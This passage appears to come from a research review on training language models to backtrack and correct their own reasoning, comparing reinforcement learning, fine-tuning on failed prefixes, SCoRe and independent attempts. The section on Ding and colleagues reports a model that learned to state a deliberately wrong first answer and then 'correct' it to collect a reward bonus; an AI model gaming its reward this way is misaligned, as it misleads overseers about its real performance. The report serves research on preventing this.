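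The researchers would then have each copy continue from the middle of its own failed traces and compare its recovery rate with its accuracy from a fresh start.

| Result | Better supported explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the copy that read other authors' corrections recovers better | Consistency pressure |
| Only the copy that practised alternatives recovers better | Missing practice in repair |
| Both recover better | Both contribute |
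| Neither recovers better | The model fails to notice its errors, or must learn both lessons together |

A smaller test would help explain why the model repeats a mistake after admitting it. Researchers could delete the wrong step and the admission, then have the model write the step again. If it makes the same error, it lacks the knowledge to get the step right. If it gets the step right, the earlier error in its context was causing the repetition.

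## What does reinforcement learning add to training in backtracking?

Reinforcement learning can turn backtracking that a model has merely copied into backtracking that helps it find right answers. But it can only strengthen behavior the model already shows occasionally, so it works best after training on examples has made backtracking common, or when training starts the model partway through a failing attempt. In the most direct experiment, a small model trained from failing attempts lost about half as much accuracy after a bad opening as it did before that training. Backtracking still makes traces longer and sometimes discards good work. On problems with short solutions that are quick to check, several independent attempts can be a better use of the same computation.

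### How many backtracks should the examples contain?

In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on traces with a fixed number of backtracks, then trained them with reinforcement learning. The reward was 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for using the required format. Besides Countdown and Sudoku, they used Arc 1D, in which the model must infer a rule that transforms one row of numbers into another. The table gives accuracy after both stages of training.

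| Task | Backtracks per example | Qwen2.5, 3B | Qwen2.5, 7B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | 0 | 90.1% | 94.1% | 91.5% |
| | 1 | 86.9% | 92.1% | 85.3% |
| | 2 | 86.1% | 89.3% | 87.2% |
| | 3 | 84.8% | 91.4% | 82.6% |
| Countdown | 0 | 38.9% | 38.6% | 37.6% |
| | 1 | 69.7% | 59.4% | 63.0% |
| | 2 | 60.8% | 57.7% | 48.2% |
| | 3 | 32.4% | 31.4% | 44.4% |
| Sudoku | 0 | 14.4% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
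| | 1 | 0.0% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| | 5 | 28.9% | 32.1% | 25.2% |
| | 10 | 0.0% | 28.0% | 26.9% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracks in the training examples. The Countdown result is the most reliable, since one backtrack worked best for all three models and for a newer 2-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Sudoku result is less reliable because the smaller Qwen model solved no puzzles after training on examples with one or ten backtracks, but solved 14.4 percent after examples without backtracks. Difficulty alone is unlikely to produce that pattern, so some training runs probably failed for other reasons.

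The trained model also uses a different number of backtracks than its examples contain. On Countdown, the smaller Qwen model's outputs averaged 109 tokens after training on examples without backtracks and 796 after training on examples with one. A printed example with one backtrack is only a few lines long, so reinforcement learning seems to have greatly expanded the search that the examples introduced.

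### What happens without the examples?

Reinforcement learning alone raised the smaller Qwen model's Countdown accuracy from 0.4 to 47.9 percent. The model reached only 38.9 percent after fine-tuning on examples without backtracks, so those examples lowered its accuracy here. It already retried failed calculations without being shown how, but clumsily. In one trace with the target 194, it reached 129 and 98 twice each by multiplying and adding the same numbers.

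On Sudoku, the reward stayed at 0.1, the amount the model earned for format alone. The model never solved a puzzle, so there was no success to reinforce. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which reinforcement learning did not lead models with weak Korean reasoning to correct their wrong solutions. In the maze study by Saha and colleagues, the larger model initially had no chance of stepping back in 2,422 dead ends, and RLVR reduced that number by only about a quarter.

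Fine-tuning examples must supply more than the wording of a correction to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. When Cai and colleagues fine-tuned models on their best traces paired with the wrong problems, reinforcement learning barely improved the models. One of these models wrote "Let me go back to step 2", reached 933, wrote that this matched the problem, and then gave an answer unrelated to its working. Traces that were paired with the right problem but ended in a wrong answer prepared models about as well as correct traces on most tasks.

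It is less clear how far these results extend to ordinary mathematics. A 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 25.7 percent on MATH, a large set of competition problems, after training on examples with one backtrack, and 20.8 percent after training on the original solutions. But a much stronger model had rewritten the solutions to add the backtracks, and the rewriting may have helped in other ways.

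### How a reward can teach a model to retreat

*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) proves that rewarding only the outcome can teach a model to backtrack in a simple setting. The setting is a graph with a fork that leads to W branches. Each branch is a chain of K pairs of nodes, with L parallel edges inside each pair and a single edge between one pair and the next. The model must reach the end of a target branch, but its moves don't depend on which branch is the target, so it often reaches a wrong end and has to return to the fork.

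When the model backtracks, it repeatedly reaches a node where one edge leads further back and L edges lead forward. A model that chooses at random continues back with probability 1/(L + 1), or one time in six when L = 5, and it has to get past K such nodes. Fine-tuning on shortest paths trains only forward moves, so it doesn't correct this, and the time to reach the target grows in proportion to W × Lᴷ, where W is the number of branches. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for each step, teaches the model to keep going back, and the time grows only in proportion to W × K. For W = 3, K = 3 and L = 5, these expressions equal 375 and 9.

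The model in the proof is a table of move probabilities, not a transformer, and it sometimes backtracks even before training. It also cannot stop early with a guess, so the length penalty can only make its search more efficient. Wei and Kim also prove that fine-tuning a fresh model on the trained model's traces makes the fresh model just as efficient. In this setting, a model needs training text that contains backtracking, and reinforcement learning is one way to produce that text.

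### One long search or many short attempts?

Backtracking uses computation that a model could instead use for fresh attempts. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* compares the two methods using the same amount of computation for each. The researchers trained one model from scratch on logs of a depth-first search and another on only the correct solutions from those logs. At test time, the first model wrote a single search of up to 4,096 tokens, while the second made many independent attempts. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct.

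Long traces take more compute per token because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. By the researchers' formula, generating one trace of 4,096 tokens with their 17-million-parameter Countdown model takes about 1.5 times as much compute as generating 64 solutions of 64 tokens each.

Independent attempts did better on Countdown, and backtracking did better on Sudoku. The researchers identify two ways in which the logs held the Countdown model back:

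- **A prescribed search order.** The search algorithm solved only 57 percent of the problems, and the model trained on its logs made similar mistakes. Increasing the model's size to 144 million parameters did not help. The solution-trained model was free to find a better method and solved most problems within ten attempts.
- **Excess length.** The logs spelled out every step, including ones the model could have worked out internally. Leaving out the last step of each search raised the number of solved problems from 102 to 124 out of 200, which made the model about as good as the one making independent attempts.

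The algorithm solved about 98 percent of the Sudoku puzzles, so copying it barely limited accuracy. Sudoku solutions are also much longer, with 50 to 60 empty cells to fill in these puzzles, compared with three steps in Countdown with four numbers.

Suppose a solution has m steps and a model gets each one right half the time. If it starts over after any mistake, it needs 2ᵐ attempts on average. If it notices each wrong step immediately and redoes only that step, it needs 2m steps on average. For m = 3, that is eight attempts versus six steps, and for m = 50, about 10¹⁵ attempts versus 100 steps.

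To test whether depth explains the difference, the researchers joined two Countdown problems into one. The advantage of independent attempts shrank and sometimes reversed. But the first half of the joined problem had its own target, so the model could also check its work halfway, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this check from that of depth. Filling in ten more Sudoku cells beforehand reduced the advantage of backtracking for a 38-million-parameter model, but there was no clear trend for a smaller one.

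Reinforcement learning with GRPO then affected the two Countdown models very differently. The log-trained model now solved nearly 70 percent of the problems at full length, more than the algorithm it had learned from, and its mistakes became less like the algorithm's. The solution-trained model's single-attempt accuracy rose to about 42 percent, but extra attempts now helped little because they were so similar. The problems it newly solved on the first attempt were ones it could already solve within 64 attempts before this training.

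Reinforcement learning improved the log-trained model's search but narrowed the range of answers the solution-trained model tried. Even so, the log-trained model only caught up with what the solution-trained model had achieved through repeated attempts before reinforcement learning. A developer who can easily check answers might therefore do just as well without search logs or reinforcement learning, at least on this game.

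### Why a second attempt is hard to train

In an earlier project, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct its first answer in a second attempt. They had it solve MATH problems, told it that its solution might contain an error, and had it try again. Before training, its accuracy fell from 52.6 percent on the first attempt to 41.4 percent on the second.

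After fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with right ones, the model's accuracy rose by only 1.8 points from its first attempt to its second. The model got better at correcting a fixed set of wrong answers, but worse at correcting its own. Ordinary reinforcement learning removed this mismatch by training the model on its own answers. But a model can earn the full reward either by correcting a bad first attempt or by making a good first attempt and repeating it. In practice, both attempts improved together and the model soon stopped changing its answers.

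Their method, SCoRe, has two stages designed to prevent this collapse.

1. The reward depends on the second attempt, while a penalty keeps the first attempt close to the original model's. The model cannot gain much by improving its first attempt, so it has to learn to revise.
2. Both attempts earn rewards, r₁ and r₂, and the second also earns a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁).

With α = 2, for example, the second attempt gets a reward of 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right answer, and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

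SCoRe raised accuracy to 60.0 percent on the first attempt and 64.4 percent on the second. The change in accuracy between attempts went from −11.2 to +4.4 points, mostly because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems on which it did so fell from 15.8 to 1.4 percent, while the share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6 to 5.8 percent. On a programming test with another Gemini model, corrections rose more clearly, from 7.9 to 15.2 percent.

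The bonus can also encourage wrong first attempts if training credits the first attempt with the total reward for both. With α = 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 in total, while two right answers earn 2. The problem evidently did not arise in SCoRe, where first attempts became more accurate.

In a later experiment with images, a model did learn to make errors that it could then correct. Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model give a first and a second answer in one response, separated by a special token. When they rewarded only the final answer, the two answers remained about equally accurate. When they gave a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong first answer and 0.75 for two correct answers, the model began, after about 200 updates, to reason correctly, state a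 wrong answer and then "correct" it.

Ding and colleagues solved this by recombining the model's own responses. They took eight responses to a question and paired every first answer with every second answer, making 64 pairs. If six of the first answers are wrong and two of the second answers are right, 12 of those pairs have a wrong answer followed by a right one. They trained on a balanced selection of 16 pairs and at first changed only the probabilities of the second answer, so that training could not reward a wrong first answer.

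The resulting model averaged 71.7 percent on seven benchmarks, compared with 70.7 percent for the best ordinary reinforcement learning method and 68.6 percent with randomly paired answers. But because the second answer in a recombined pair was not written in response to the first, the model may have learned to solve the problem again more than to find its mistake.

### Starting inside a failed attempt

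Choosing a model's opening for it is a simpler way to keep it from earning its reward through a better opening. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* does this when training DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that the model almost always gets right. At 95 percent accuracy, all 16 attempts in a group are correct 44 percent of the time, and such a group provides no training signal.

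1. The model made 128 attempts at each of 7,500 MATH questions. They kept 2,147 questions with 121 to 127 correct attempts.
2. For each question, they took one failed attempt and cut it at every tenth of its length, from 10 to 90 percent.
3. The model wrote 32 continuations from each cut. They kept the prefix whose success rate was closest to 50 percent, where right-or-wrong rewards vary most.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model received the question and this prefix, wrote 16 continuations and earned a reward for each correct answer.

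The bad opening is part of the input, so training does not make it more likely. The model gets the reward only if it reaches the right answer from that opening.

Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6 to 44.5 percent. Ordinary RLVR reached 40.7 percent when training on the same questions and 44.0 percent when training on an equal number of new, medium-difficulty questions. The exact choice of prefix mattered little, since cutting every failed attempt in half gave 44.3 percent.

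In the recovery test, on 131 questions from MATH-500, each model continued from the openings of its own failed attempts, and then of its own successful ones. These are the results with the first 30 percent of an attempt as the prefix:

| Training | From the beginning | After a failed opening | After a successful opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| RLVR on the same questions | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
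| RLVR on medium questions | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Failed prefixes, chosen for 50% success | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| Failed prefixes, cut in half | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

This is the most direct test of the idea that models recover badly because they lack practice. The models practiced continuing from their own bad openings, without written corrections or a teacher. A model trained on medium questions was about as accurate as these models when solving problems from the beginning, but it lost 16.9 points after a failed opening, while the models trained on failed prefixes lost 6.5 and 3.3. Greater general accuracy therefore can't explain their better recovery.

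The test gives weaker evidence about why practice helps. A model trained only on bad openings may learn to repair mistakes, or it may learn to rely less on earlier text. Relying less on earlier text would also reduce the benefit of successful openings, and that benefit did shrink from 20.0 points to about 12.

The researchers treat this smaller benefit as a mild drawback, but it partly follows from better recovery. The model in the earlier example opens well 70 percent of the time and then succeeds in 80 percent of cases. If its recovery from bad openings improves from 20 to 50 percent, the benefit of continuing from a successful attempt's opening falls from 12 points to 3, even though it handles good openings as before. But its accuracy when continuing from successful attempts' openings hardly changes, whereas the real models' accuracy fell by about 5 points, so they probably did abandon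 some sound work. Giving every model the same successful openings would show how much they abandoned.

All this evidence comes from one small model on mathematics. Finding the failed attempts and choosing the prefixes took about 5.3 billion tokens, though the researchers estimate that simpler sampling could cut this to about 0.75 billion.

### Does it matter whose mistakes the model practises on?

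*DenoiseRL* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) takes failed openings from a weaker model and adjusts their length during training. After each update, the share of the failed attempt that the model sees changes by 0.2 × (recovery rate − 0.75). If all 16 continuations succeed, the share rises by 5 percentage points, and if half succeed, it falls by 5.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 42.2 percent on five benchmarks, compared with 39.6 percent for GRPO. Training with correct openings from the same weak model gave only 36.6 percent, so using an opening does not by itself explain the gain. But openings made of random tokens gave 40.5 percent, about a third of the gain over GRPO, so part of the benefit seems to come from any disturbance, as with scheduled sampling.

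The model's own failed openings gave 40.7 percent, hardly more than random tokens did. This result fits poorly with the exposure bias explanation, which implies that a model most needs practice on its own mistakes. However, these openings came from the model before training and may have become too easy. In a separate measurement with openings of fixed length, they lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points late in training. In the failure-prefix study, collecting fresh failures partway through training raised average accuracy a little further, from 44.5 to 45.0 percent.

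*Self-ReSET* (2026) extends the approach by starting a model from its own unsafe reasoning and rewarding it for returning to a safe answer.

### When is it better to start over?

Revising can also make a correct answer wrong. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) compared first and revised answers from 29 open models. On primary-school mathematics problems, one 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed 19.1 percent of its initially correct answers to wrong ones, but revision still raised its accuracy by 25.5 points. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) argues that changing approach is valuable because a failure shows which approach to abandon, so switching at random loses most of the benefit.

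Even after training on failed prefixes, the model scored 53.4 percent when it started from the beginning and 46.9 percent when it continued from a failed opening. Starting over is therefore more likely to succeed when there is a reliable sign that an attempt is going wrong, though the model has to generate the opening again. *Re²* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach models to decide for themselves when to abandon an unpromising trace and start over.

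Restarting also discards any sound steps. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) describes failed attempts at 2026 AIME problems in which continuing from an early point often succeeded, but continuing from a later point rarely did. For such attempts, it may be best to return to just before the success rate drops sharply, which keeps the useful beginning.

Independent attempts make the most sense when a solution takes few steps, a program can check the answer with little compute, and the model's attempts differ from one another. Backtracking is better when solutions are long and the model can detect mistakes along the way. If no program can check the answers, a majority vote can still choose among independent attempts, and Wen and colleagues found that this beat one long trace. The two methods can also be combined. With 32 solutions per problem, a vote over independent attempts raised SCoRe's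 accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote over 16 attempts, each revised once, raised it by 10.5.
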